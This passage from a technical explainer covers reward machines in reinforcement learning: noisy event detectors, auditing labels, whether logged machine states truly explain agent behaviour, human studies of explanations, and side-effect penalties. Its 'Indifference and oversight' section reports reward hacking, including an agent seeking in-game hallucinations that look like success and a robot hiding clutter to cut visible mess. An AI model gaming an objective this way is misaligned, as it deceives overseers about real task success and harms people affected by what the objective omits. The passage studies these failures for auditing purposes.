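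Discarding doubtful episodes as noise is sensible for random errors but risky for rare hazards. Suppose a decoration broke in only one episode, and its labels were doubtful. If the penalty for getting that episode wrong is 2, and an arrow for the decoration would add 3 to the machine's length, the best-scoring machine omits the arrow. A reader of the finished diagram can't tell that the system discarded a real breakage as noise.

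The method also assumes that the agent always receives a correct signal of whether the episode has ended and whether it reached the goal. In a real office, someone would have to provide that signal, which may be as hard as detecting the coffee.

In grid-world tests, agents trained this way performed about as well as agents with handmade machines, even though the learned machines may have been imperfect. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, the 2026 successor, extends the method to continuous environments and reports similar results. Its agents also outperformed agents that used a recurrent neural network as memory instead of a reward machine. These comparisons measure the agents' performance, so they are only indirect evidence that the learned machines are correct.

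### A vision model as the labelling function

In Parac and Ardon's system, the reward depends on the reported events, so false reports can change it. A vision-language model reports the events by answering a question about each one from images of the environment. On the robot tasks, its accuracy ranged from 59.0 percent for whether the window was fully open to 99.3 percent for whether a cube was in the drawer. It was 74.6 percent for whether the drawer was open.

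The window was fully open in 36.1 percent of the images, so a detector that never reported an open window would have been right in 63.9 percent of them. The published figures imply that the model reported an open window in about 40 percent of the images where it was open and 30 percent of those where it wasn't, so its reports give very little information about whether the window was open.

A small neural network then learned to imitate the vision model, and it supplied the labels when the researchers tested the agents. In the grid environment, the network was more accurate than the vision model, at nearly 100 percent against 99.6 percent. For the open window, accuracy stayed about the same, at 58.3 percent. A plausible explanation is that a network trained on many examples averages out scattered errors but learns systematic ones.

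To limit the damage, Parac and Ardon keep a probability for each machine state, calculated from the reports, each detector's measured error rates and the rules mentioned earlier about which events can occur together. In their worked example, the task is to reach something red. If the detector reports red but no shape, which the rules don't allow, the probability that the machine is still in its start state is 94 percent. If it reports both red and a circle, the probability that the machine has finished the task is 84 percent.

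The agent's reward is the change in the expected total it has earned so far. If reaching red is worth 1, the agent receives about 0.06 after the suspicious report and 0.84 after the plausible one, and neither number appears in the diagram.

The method made a large difference on three of the four robot tasks. These are the success rates, with true labels for comparison:

| Task | Naive | Independent updating | Parac and Ardon's method | True labels |
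|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The closing-and-locking task depends most on the unreliable reports. Changing the learning algorithm while keeping the same labels raised the success rate from 0.53 to 0.92, so how much labelling errors reduce success also depends on how the agent learns.

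Parac and Ardon then added random errors to correct labels in a grid task where the agent had to visit six objects. When each event in a label had a 2 percent chance of being flipped, the naive method had the wrong machine state at some point in 46 percent of episodes, and its success rate fell to 0.55. Their own method still reached 0.79, while independent updating failed completely. At a 5 percent chance, their method's success rate was 0.52. But when they set the method's assumed error rate to twice the true rate, its success rate fell to zero, so someone has to measure the detectors' error rates before relying on the method.

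The experiments don't test whether agents seek out the detector's errors. In the robot tasks, the agents learned from a fixed set of recordings, so they couldn't explore to find such errors. The grid environment was the only one where agents learned by acting, and the detector there was almost perfect.

### What becomes of the single machine state

Independent updating, temporal dependency modelling, both versions of Parać and colleagues' method and Parac and Ardon's system all track a probability for each machine state. The diagram is as readable as before, but an episode no longer follows a single path through it. After a doubtful coffee report, the record might be "50 percent u₀, 50 percent u₁". A policy that receives both numbers might send the agent back to the coffee machine to make sure, although it would send the agent straight to the office if u₁ were at 100 percent. A reader must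 therefore consider infinitely many cases for each square, instead of the two that exact machine states give, and the policy's behaviour may change at any probability.

Rewards based on probabilities also weaken the results of model checking. Suppose the system assigns a 90 percent probability to the agent having broken a decoration, and the agent then delivers the coffee. Under Parac and Ardon's rule, the agent would earn a reward of about 0.1, even though the machine never rewards a delivery after a breakage. A model checker that examined only the machine would not detect this reward.

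A single state is easier to read but can be misleading. The naive driving agent always had a definite machine state, but that state was wrong whenever the agent reversed through a red light. An audit record should include the probabilities and the original reports as well as the most likely state.

### Conditions on raw observations

Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines don't need a separate labelling function, because their transitions test the environment's variables directly. For example, the condition for the office might be 2 ≤ x < 3 and 5 ≤ y < 6, where x and y give the agent's position. This avoids the errors a labelling function could make when translating that position into an event.

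The reader must now check that the coordinates match the office, which requires a map and knowing the coordinates' origin and units. If someone moves the coffee machine, a condition based on its old position will keep advancing the reward machine when the agent visits the empty corner. The coordinates may also come from an inaccurate sensor.

This approach is much less useful for camera images. Krug and Neider's algorithm can learn conditions that set a lower and an upper limit for each variable. Two coordinates need four limits, while a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 values and would need 24,576. Even then, a range for each pixel would describe a coffee cup poorly. A neural network could recognize the cup, but using one would bring back the labelling function.

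Learned limits are also partly arbitrary. If the agent earned a reward at x = 2.4 but not at 1.7 or 3.2, the lower limit could be anywhere between 1.7 and 2.4. For observations that none of the learned conditions cover, the algorithm adds an arrow that leaves the state unchanged and gives a reward of 0. A reader may think someone decided that nothing important happens there, when the agent may never have been there. The algorithm also learns from rewards that the environment supplies, so some other program must already detect when the agent has reached the office.

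### Auditing a labelling function

An audit should measure false and missed reports separately for each event. Overall accuracy can be high despite important errors, especially for rare events. In Parac and Ardon's grid environment, the vision model was 99.4 percent accurate about circles, but 11.5 percent of its circle reports were false. The auditor should also record the machine state at each error, since a false office report does nothing in u₀ but gives the agent a reward of 1 in u₁.

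The test data should include runs by the trained agent as well as random ones, because training changes which places the agent visits. Showing the detector the same scene several times from slightly different positions helps distinguish random errors from systematic ones. The auditor can also train an agent to trigger false reports, which may find something like the red cup before the real agent does. These tests need repeating after any retraining, because the new policy may visit places that the old one avoided.

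Demonstrating a low error rate takes a lot of data. As with the sampled label sequences earlier, 299 random checks without a false report show only that the rate is below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At a rate of 1 percent, 63 percent of 100-step episodes would still contain a false report. To keep false reports to one episode in 100, the rate per step must be about 0.01 percent, which would take roughly 30,000 steps without an error to demonstrate. Those steps must come from varied scenes, because repeated pictures of the same shelf add little evidence beyond the first.

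The auditor should also draw a random sample of rewarded episodes and have someone check, without using the detector, whether the coffee reached the office. The share that fail is an estimate of the fraction of rewards given for deliveries that never happened.

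## Explaining the agent's behaviour by the machine's state

If the labels are right, the machine state gives a simple running account of an episode. A program can record the state at every step and turn it into a sentence such as "coffee collected, delivery outstanding". This account explains the rewards completely, but it explains the agent's actions only if the policy responds to the machine state, which needs a separate test.

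### Reading a run from its log

The log needs five things for each step: the environment state, the machine state, the action, the label and the reward. Suppose the coffee machine stands in an alcove above a corridor, ten steps from the start and three from the office. The end of the log might look like this, with the machine state as it was before each move:

| Step | Square | Machine state | Action | Label | Reward |
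|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | corridor, below the alcove | u₀ | up | coffee | 0 |
| 11 | alcove | u₁ | down | none | 0 |
| 12 | corridor, below the alcove | u₁ | left | none | 0 |
| 13 | corridor, beside the office | u₁ | left | office | 1 |

The next step is to describe each machine state in words. The description of u₀ is "coffee outstanding", and that of u₁ is "coffee collected, delivery outstanding". A person can write these descriptions, or a program can derive them from the transitions. For u₁, the condition on the transition into the state gives "coffee collected", and the condition on the rewarded transition out of it gives "delivery outstanding". Derived descriptions always agree with the transitions, but a language model's description may not.

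The translation can include only what is recorded in the machine's state. In Alechina and Logan's machine for coffee and mail, the agent reaches the same state whichever it collects first. Readers can learn from the text for that state that the agent has both, but they have to look back at the labels to find the order.

### Changing the labels and rerunning the machine

An auditor can also use the log to answer some "what if" questions. For example, to find out what the reward would have been if the agent had broken a decoration at step 12, a program adds "decoration" to the label for that step and reruns the machine from the start, without needing the agent or the map. The machine enters the "broken" state at step 12, and the agent gets no reward for reaching the office.

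A program can do this for every event at every step. The run has 13 steps and the vocabulary has eight events, so there are 104 ways to add or remove a single event. Fifteen reduce the total reward to 0: removing the coffee, removing the final office, or adding a decoration at any of the 13 steps. Two more, adding an office at step 11 or 12, only make the reward arrive earlier. The other 87 don't affect the reward. A full explanation of the reward therefore consists of 15 facts, 13 of which are that no decoration occurred at a particular step.

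A rerun shows what an altered sequence of events would have earned, but the agent might not have produced that sequence. Suppose the coffee machine had been empty, so the label at step 10 contained no coffee. The rerun keeps the later labels, in which the agent reaches the office, and gives 0 because it has no coffee. An agent that was still in u₀ might have gone to another coffee machine and earned 1 a little later. Finding out requires running the policy from step 10 in a simulator or in the building. The altered sequence may also be impossible on the map, for example if it includes a decoration when there is none near the corridor.

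### What the machine state leaves unexplained

A reader can tell from the log what progress the machine has recorded so far, which event would earn a reward next, and why a particular reward was 0 or 1. The log doesn't show why the agent went left instead of right at step 12, what the policy was responding to, or whether the agent was trying to reach the office.

The program computes the explanation from the labels, without using the policy, so any two agents that produce the same labels get the same explanation. For example, if an untrained agent moves at random and happens to step on the coffee square, its log entry from then on is "coffee collected, delivery outstanding", the same as an expert's. The entry stays the same even if the agent then walks into a wall for a hundred steps.

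Research on explaining agents usually separates such questions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of interactions, or one action. A translated log is an explanation of a sequence, and it covers only the part that affects the reward. The survey includes Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' work on learned automata under interpretable policies, but notes that explainability was not the aim of this group of methods.

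### Testing whether the policy uses the machine state

The policy receives the reward machine's state as an input, but a neural network can learn to ignore it. If the coffee machine stood in the corridor on the way to the office, the agent would never need to cross the same square twice. A policy that ignored the reward machine's state and learned one action per square would then make every delivery from the usual starting point. The log would show that every delivery succeeded, but the explanation "it went left because it had the coffee" would be false.

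In the run above, the agent stood on the same corridor square at steps 10 and 12, but moved up the first time and left the second. If the policy is deterministic and receives only the square and the machine state, a change in the machine state must have caused the different moves. A robot with a camera would be harder to interpret, because the image at step 12 might show a cup in its gripper, and the policy could be responding to the cup rather than the machine state.

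A direct test changes the machine state and nothing else:

1. List the squares where the explanation predicts different actions for u₀ and u₁. Squares from which the coffee and the office lie in the same direction are no use.
2. Give the policy each of these squares with u₀ and record its action, then do the same with u₁.
3. Count the squares where both actions are the predicted ones. A policy that ignores the machine state scores 0, and one that picks among four directions at random scores 1 in 16 on average.
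4. Make a change of similar size to an input that should not matter, to check that the policy doesn't switch actions after any disturbance.

Some of these combinations may never have occurred in training. A policy trained on the first part of the route only in u₀ could behave arbitrarily there in u₁, and a failure would show little about its normal behaviour. This is less of a problem for agents trained with Toro Icarte and colleagues' method, which replays each real move from every machine state so that the policy also learns from unvisited combinations. With the camera, setting the state to u₀ while a cup is visible creates a contradiction that the agent would normally meet only after a detector error. The test would still be useful because the agent's response would show which input takes precedence.

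Even a perfect score doesn't fully explain the agent's behaviour. If the office was always to the left in training, u₁ may trigger "go left", and the agent will then walk past the office if someone moves it. To check for this, the auditor has to move the office as well. The result also applies only to the squares tested, and it doesn't show that the machine state is the main influence on the agent's actions, since the colour of the carpet might matter as much. Nor does it explain why the agent chooses one of two routes that lead to the same event.

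A poor score means that the translated log shouldn't be used to explain the agent's actions. The agent may still be good at the task, as the corridor example shows.

### Agents that have to work out the state

Nobody seems to have published this test for an agent trained with a reward machine. The closest evidence is *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher. It tests whether an agent that earns reward also learns the state behind it or finds a shortcut that only correlates with reward. The agents in the study never saw the automaton's state.

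In each episode, a sequence of symbols moves a hidden automaton from state to state. At each step the agent has a 50 percent chance of choosing the symbol, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees the symbols, whether it is in control, and how much time remains. It earns 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

In the simplest task, the agent earns the reward if the sequence contains an even number of 1s. An agent that keeps track of the count can always win when it controls the last symbol and wins half the time otherwise, so the best possible success rate is 75 percent. Random play wins 50 percent of the time, or 67 percent of the best possible rate. Allchin reports all rewards as a share of the best possible, so that results on the same task can be compared even if episodes differ in length or the agent controls a different share of the steps.

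To see whether a network has learned the state, Allchin trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the true state from the network's internal activity. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the most common state, and 1 means it is always right. The agents use a recurrent neural network, which carries memory from step to step. The same kind of network succeeds when Allchin trains it directly to predict the state, so the agents had enough capacity to learn it.

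The main experiment used 153 randomly generated automata with three to seven states, and five training runs on each. Allchin counted the state as learned if the average probe score was at least 0.5.

| Type of automaton | Number | State not learned | State learned, reward under 85% of best | State learned, reward at least 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

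In a permutation automaton, no symbol ever takes two different states to the same next state. Two different states therefore stay different whatever symbols follow, and an agent that loses track of the state can't recover it by waiting for a particular symbol. The office machine isn't a permutation automaton, because coffee leads to u₁ from both u₀ and u₁. A machine that rewards every tenth delivery is much closer to one. Allchin also extracted automata from seven logs of real processes, such as loan applications and building permits. None of them was a permutation automaton, and agents learned all seven.

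In this study, agents that didn't learn an automaton's state usually performed badly too, so successful shortcuts were rare. Of the 106 automata whose state the agents didn't learn, there were only two on which they still earned at least 85 percent of the best reward, and the median was 48 percent. However, Allchin kept only automata on which the best play clearly beats random play, which excludes the tasks where a crude shortcut would work best. The automata were also small, and results depended on the training algorithm and its budget.

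For reward machines, the more relevant failure may be that an agent knows the state but doesn't use it well. A reward machine supplies the state, so the agent doesn't have to remember it, but the agent still has to learn what to do in each state. Agents learned the state on 47 automata, yet on 21 of those their reward stayed below 85 percent of the best. Performance alone doesn't show whether an agent failed to learn the state or failed to use it. Among nine tasks on which agents were visibly below the best result, the probe ranged from almost useless to highly accurate.

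Allchin also ran a version of the intervention test. Since the agents had no state input to change, Allchin altered the network's internal activity in the direction that the probe associated with another state, and checked whether the agent switched to the action that the automaton implied. In a task where the sequence had to end in 101, the agents made this switch in 4 to 47 percent of cases, depending on the training run. Random changes of the same size produced the predicted action in 4 to 7 percent of cases. In two of the five runs, the probe could read the state, but changes in the probe's direction had no more effect than random ones.

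Seven other agents had received extra training to predict the true state. For them, the predicted switch occurred in 32 to 68 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 percent for random changes, so they clearly used the state, though far from every time. These figures can't replace a test on a reward machine agent, because changing an explicit input is a cleaner intervention than altering a network's internal activity. But they show that a network can contain accurate information about the state and make little use of it.

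### Explanations based on temporal logic

Explaining an action usually requires comparing it with an alternative. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) presents a system that does this for an agent with several temporal logic rules, some more important than others. In its example, a shopping robot should leave the shop with as many items as possible but, more importantly, shouldn't steal. It can afford the glasses or the watch, but not both, and it buys the glasses.

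Suppose the user asks why the agent didn't leave with everything. The system first checks that the agent did leave something behind, and then whether it could have left with everything. If not, the system answers that this was impossible. Otherwise it adds the user's alternative as the most important rule and plans again. The best plan is now to pick up both items, pay for the watch and walk out. The system compares the rules this plan breaks with those the original plan broke, and replies that the alternative "would have violated more important rules". If the user asks which ones, it answers that the agent would have left without paying for the glasses.

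The system can also find the smallest set of facts that proves a rule was broken, much like the 15 facts behind the reward for the coffee. This proof helps only if the user understands the rule perfectly, and the experiments on reading temporal logic make that hard to assume.

The same comparison would work for the office machine. If someone asked why the agent didn't cut through a room with a decoration in the way, a planner could find the best run that does so and report that it earns 0 instead of 1. But the method requires a known map and a world without chance, so it couldn't handle the slippery floor, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of rules. More fundamentally, the comparison explains the shopping robot's choice because the robot is a planner that chooses by comparing plans against its rules. A trained network doesn't choose this way, so the same answer would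 show why the action was a good one but not why the network chose it.

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, start instead from a trained policy, which they run many times to build a simplified model whose states record which robot has completed which task. Of the published methods, this comes closest to explaining a policy by machine state. A user might ask why two robots don't remove an obstacle before another robot puts out a fire. A model checker searches the simplified model for a run with that order. If it finds none, the system samples more behaviour from promising points and searches again. If it still finds none, it works out what distinguishes the states in which the obstacle is gone and reports, for example, that the fire must be put out first.

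The model contains only what the policy did in the samples, so "has to" may be too strong. The system would produce the same sentence if the robots could clear the obstacle at any time but had learned to deal with the fire first, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the building requires that order.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) leaves the interpretation to the user. The user fills in a form describing which clips to show, and the system converts it into temporal logic to search a library of recorded clips. For a simulated car, the form allows 30,000 queries, such as one for clips that start in lane 1 and end in lane 4. Participants with some knowledge of AI did better at finding faulty behaviour with this system than with a fixed selection of clips.

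The idea would combine well with a reward machine's log. An auditor could ask for every clip in which the machine is in u₁ and the agent moves away from the office. Unlike the translated log, these clips would reveal an agent that isn't pursuing the delivery, but only if the agent had behaved that way while being recorded.

### Whether explanations help people

Most papers on explaining agents don't test their explanations on people. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey in which only 16 of 74 papers did. The existing tests measure quite different things, and the results depend heavily on what is measured.

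Towers and colleagues trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They showed 100 participants a moment from a game with an explanation and asked which goal the agent had. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

| Explanation | Correct | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
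| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Picture highlighting what influenced the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but the description barely helped them. When they were very confident in an answer based on it, they were right only 21 percent of the time. The reward forecast worked well mainly for the agent that tried to lose a life. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so participants could recognize it from the minus sign.

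A reader who has the reward machine already knows what the agent was trained to do, so this question would be too easy. The pattern is still relevant because an explanation like "Coffee collected, delivery outstanding" is short and clear, and people could rate it highly without being able to predict anything from it.

Explanations can help a great deal when they supply a fact people lack. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed 70 participants videos of an agent failing to make coffee in a Minecraft-like kitchen because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants chose the cause from 16 combinations. They all saw four snapshots of the run, and one group also saw a generated picture next to each snapshot, showing what the world should have looked like for the agent to act correctly. That group was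 right 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 26.5 percent for the other group.

These pictures show what would have to be different for the agent's policy to produce a different action. The intervention test does the same for the machine state. However, Singh and colleagues trained the agents in a kitchen that never changed so that any change would disrupt their behaviour, and the causes were easy to show in a picture. Even with the pictures, only 27 percent of participants found the cause when the missing object wasn't needed for the recipe.

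Boggess and colleagues found an even larger difference. Their 88 participants read why one plan was impossible and then judged whether a new plan would work. On average, they answered 3.1 of four questions correctly with the new explanations and 0.6 with explanations from an older method that the researchers had adapted. But the older method explained only the first problem with a plan, and some questions couldn't be answered without knowing the second. The result therefore shows only that complete explanations are better than incomplete ones. Participants' ratings of understanding, satisfaction and detail were only slightly higher with the new explanations.

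A comparison can also fail to test the explanation method. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues developed the language component of the shopping robot's answers. In their user study, people rated its dialogues as more intelligible than those of two alternatives. Kasenberg and colleagues later pointed out that the study doesn't support the method used to find the explanations, because all three versions used the same one and differed mainly in wording.

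No published study seems to have tested explanations based on reward machine state with human participants. A useful study would ask participants to predict agents' next moves with and without the translated log, using some agents that respond to the machine state and some that ignore it. If the log made participants more confident about both kinds of agent but more accurate about only one, it would be misleading them about the other.

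## What the agent does between events

Any two agents that produce the same labels get the same explanation from the log and earn the same rewards, however differently they behave between events. This limits what anyone can learn from reading the machine.

### Equal labels earn equal rewards

Take two runs that have the same label at every step, counting the steps where the label is empty. Under a simple reward machine, they earn the same reward at every step. The proof follows the machine through both runs at once:

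1. Both runs start in u₀.
2. Suppose that after some number of steps both runs are in the same machine state, u. The next label, σ, is the same in both. Since δᵤ and δᵣ depend only on u and σ, both runs move to δᵤ(u, σ) and earn δᵣ(u, σ).
3. The runs therefore agree after one step, then after two, and so on to the end.

Discounting makes no difference, because the same rewards arrive at the same times. The proof uses only Toro Icarte and colleagues' definition of a simple reward machine.

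Likewise, two policies that produce every label sequence with the same probability have the same expected reward. The machine doesn't rank one above the other, so an auditor won't find a preference between them by reading the machine, running a model checker on it or comparing it with another machine.

What the agent does between events can affect its reward only by changing or delaying a later label. An agent that slides on a wet floor into a decoration fails the delivery, and one that bumps into somebody and stops for three steps gets its reward of 1 later. If the agent causes harm without changing or delaying a label, the harm doesn't reduce its reward.

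### Seventy routes to the office

Suppose the office is four squares to the right of the coffee and four squares up, with open floor around them and no marked squares between them. A shortest route takes eight moves, four right and four up in any order, so there are 8! / (4! × 4!) = 70 shortest routes. Each produces seven empty labels and then {office}, so all 70 earn a reward of 1 on the eighth step.

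Suppose a cleaner mops the middle square of this block. An agent can reach that square in six ways and go on from it in six ways, so 36 of the 70 routes cross the wet floor and 34 avoid it. The vocabulary has no event for a wet floor, so the machine gives the same reward for all of them. A trained agent's route depends on accidents of training, such as how the algorithm breaks ties between equally good actions, so two agents trained on the same machine may take different routes.

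If the cleaner mops all five squares of the block's middle row, every shortest route crosses water. The shortest dry route goes round the end of the row and takes ten steps. At the earlier discount of 0.9 per step, the two extra steps cut the delivery's value to 81 percent of its value by the shortest route. Crossing the water is now the best policy, where before it was one of several equally good ones. It remains the best however dangerous it is to other people, as long as no label represents the danger.

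### Indifference and oversight

It doesn't matter whether the agent goes up first or right first, so a designer has no reason to mention it. Crossing a wet floor could matter to someone, but the designer may not have thought of it. Both omissions look the same on the diagram, since no arrow refers to either. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) quotes a warning from an earlier AI safety paper that an objective covering one aspect of the environment may implicitly express indifference to the rest.

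Learning algorithms do exploit what an objective leaves out. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour from the work of over 100 researchers. In one, a system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game that made it look successful. The paper illustrates the general problem with a cleaning robot that has to minimize visible clutter and could do so by hiding things under tables and in the wrong cupboards. Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour commonplace in modern AI. Their cases come from several fields, which supports this claim, but a collection of striking anecdotes can't show how often such behaviour occurs.

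The same review contains a good argument for leaving conduct open. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move on the fifth line of the board against Lee Sedol that players are taught to make only on the third or fourth. David Silver, who worked on the program, recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake, yet the move helped win the game and players have since adopted the idea. A reward for following convention would have discouraged it. Designers who want an agent to find better routes than they know of have to leave the routes unspecified, which also allows routes they would have ruled out.

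### Naming the missing event

The obvious remedy is to add "wet floor" to the vocabulary, which doubles the number of possible labels from 256 to 512 and the number of state-label combinations from 512 to 1,024. This alone doesn't change the rewards. None of the six conditions in the office machine includes "wet floor", so each row now covers both wet and dry squares.

The designer also has to add the event to the conditions. If stepping in water should end the episode, as breaking a decoration does, the designer can replace "decoration" with "decoration or wet floor", and the table still needs only six rows. A model checker can then test whether the agent earns nothing after crossing a wet floor.

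Ending the episode is a harsh response to a wet foot, and a designer might prefer to deduct something and let the agent carry on. That takes more rows. In each state, the two conditions without a decoration must split into a wet version and a dry one, which makes ten rows in all. With k events that each carry a deduction, the table has 2 × (2 × 2ᵏ + 1) rows:

| Events with a deduction | Possible labels | Rows in the table |
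|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | 6 |
| 1 | 512 | 10 |
| 3 | 2,048 | 34 |
| 10 | 262,144 | 4,098 |

A designer can avoid most of this growth by giving each deduction its own one-state, two-row machine, running these machines alongside the original, and adding up the outputs. Ten deductions then add 20 rows to the original six.

The deduction also has to be large enough. With 0.1 for each wet square, the agent would still cross the mopped row. It would first go right along a dry row, to reach the water as late as possible, and then cross a single wet square two steps from the office. Crossing there is worth 0.81 − 0.1 = 0.71, while the dry detour is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, so the deduction has to exceed about 0.15 to make the agent take the detour. If the wet row were longer, the detour would take more steps and the deduction would have to be larger. A deduction above 0.81 prevents this crossing however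 long the detour is, but if there is no dry route, the agent never delivers the coffee. A reader therefore needs the map as well as the table to tell whether "wet floor, −0.2" is enough.

Someone must also build a detector for water, and its false and missed reports then affect the reward like those for coffee.

### Charging for steps and squares

Many designers add a small penalty for every step, for example 0.01. A simple reward machine can do this by assigning the penalty to the empty label. All 70 routes still earn the same reward, because they have the same labels. The penalty affects only how long the agent takes, so in the mopped office it gives the agent another reason to take the short wet route.

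A general reward machine could use its reward function in u₁ to deduct 0.2 for each square in the middle row. Two runs with equal labels can then earn different rewards, so the proof above no longer applies. But the deduction doesn't appear in the diagram, and it goes out of date when the cleaner mops another row.

### Penalties that need no list of harms

The remedies so far require someone to think of the wet floor. Another line of research tries to penalize side effects in general, where a side effect is any change that the agent causes and the objective doesn't mention. A common form, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues attribute to Krakovna and colleagues, is

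reward − β × d(actual state, baseline state).

Here d measures how far the actual state is from a baseline state chosen for comparison, and β sets the weight of the penalty. One version of d measures how much harder it has become for the agent to reach other states. A related method, attainable utility preservation, penalizes changes in how well the agent could do at other tasks.

Nobody has to list harms, but somebody has to choose the baseline. Suppose the agent knocks over the cleaner's warning sign.

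- If the baseline is the state at the start of the run, the fallen sign counts against the agent. So does a chair that a colleague has moved, and the agent may try to stop people from moving chairs.
- If the baseline is the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing since the start, the chair no longer counts. But someone has to predict what would have happened.
- If the baseline is the result of doing nothing on the current step, the sign counts once, when it falls. With a measure that treats all changes alike, standing it up again counts as another change.

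Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans consider the early results of impact regularizers promising for some types of side effect, but they find important problems unsolved and trace them to design decisions (*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, 2021). *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), which tests attainable utility preservation, warns developers not to rely blindly on even a well-tested penalty. It adds that the penalty may lower performance on the main task, which would tempt competing companies to weaken it.

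### Counting the effect on other people

These penalties measure what the agent has done to its own abilities. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, who include Toro Icarte, Klassen and McIlraith from the original work on reward machines, measure the effect on others instead. On the last step of an episode, their agent's reward becomes

α₁ × (its own reward) + γ × α₂ × (the expected return of whoever acts next).

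The second term depends on the state the agent leaves behind, and γ is the discount. The two "caring coefficients" weight the agent's own reward (α₁) and other people's (α₂). As written, the formula also rewards the agent for helping. To penalize harm only, the designers can cap the second term at a baseline, its value in the initial state.

They tested the method in a small simulated kitchen, where one agent cooks and another uses the kitchen afterwards. They compared it with no added reward and with a method based on *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), in which the agent considers the same future tasks but imagines doing them itself. Each cell gives the extra steps for the first agent and then for the second:

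| Scenario | No added reward | Imagines itself next | Considers the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the fridge | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Cleaning up peanuts | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
| Putting back the salt | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Preheating the oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

The peanut and salt examples show why it matters whose future the agent considers. If an agent considers only its own future and has no peanut allergy, it gives the kitchen a quick clean, which is not enough for a cook with the allergy. If it is tall, it puts the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter agent takes longer to reach it.

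The coefficients can also be too high. In another test, three agents head for an exit one after another, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 each time someone walks through. The first agent crosses the garden when its coefficient for the owner is 0 and walks around it when the coefficient is 1. When the coefficient is 10, it takes a loss of 50 to build a fence, which also forces the third agent to take the long way.

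In the preprint of *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) also let two agents act at the same time. Both agents needed the only key to a workshop. Returning the key took the first agent one step and spared the second a loss of 90, so the first agent returned it once α₂ exceeded 1/90. When α₂ exceeded 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which left the first agent 8 worse off and the second 8 better off, so their total did not change.

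In these experiments, the formula produces considerate behaviour when the agent has the right information about others, but the experiments don't show where that information would come from. In most of the tests, the agent knew exactly how valuable each state would be to the next agent, and the researchers acknowledge that a wrong estimate could make the agent harmful. The formula can also give an agent a reason never to finish. Suppose the fallen sign would subtract 3 from the agent's reward at the end of an episode in the office. Delivering the coffee then earns 1 − 3 = −2, while wandering forever earns 0. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy always finishes if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy is certain to finish. The office machine, with its rewards of 0 and 1, doesn't meet these conditions.

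The added term has the same drawback for an auditor as a reward function inside a state. The diagram stays short, but it doesn't show the coefficients or the estimates of other people's prospects that help determine the agent's total reward.

### A wet floor and a fallen sign

Later work from the same group, *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023), studies effects on what people know or believe. One of its kitchen tests closely resembles the mopped office. The floor is wet, but a person can learn this only from a warning sign in the middle of the room. The robot's shortest route knocks the sign over, and the person then walks in, slips and loses 10.

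A robot with an unmodified reward took the short route. A robot that considered the person's future but assumed that people can see everything also took it, because a person who sees everything would notice the water without a sign. The robot that accounted for the person's limited view took the longer route and incurred a penalty of 2. The researchers wrote the person's possible behaviour by hand, so this too demonstrates the formula, not a robot working out what people believe.

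In both formulas that add a reward at the end, that reward counts only what other people can expect to earn after the agent has finished. It accounts for the fallen sign because the person slips after that point. It would miss the harm if the agent splashed someone on the way, unless the splash also lowered what that person could earn afterwards. The 2021 preprint's version for agents that act together adds other people's rewards at every step, so it could count the splash.

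### What the program can represent

Penalties for side effects still need a description of the world that includes the things at risk. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues show this especially clearly in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, because their planners describe each state as a list of facts, each true or false. They compare three quantities a planner could minimize: the number of facts it changes beyond its goal, the number of other agents' goals that become unreachable, and the number of other agents' existing plans that no longer work.

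In their main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches. A beaver and a raccoon can't cross the oil, but the truck can clean up to three squares. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts unnecessarily and blocked all three of the animals' goals. The plan with the fewest changes made 13 unnecessary ones and still blocked all three goals. The plan that minimized blocked goals blocked only one, though finding it took 38 seconds instead of half a second. The number of changes is therefore a poor measure of harm. In a floor-tiling problem, the plan with the fewest changes cut the unnecessary ones from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open.

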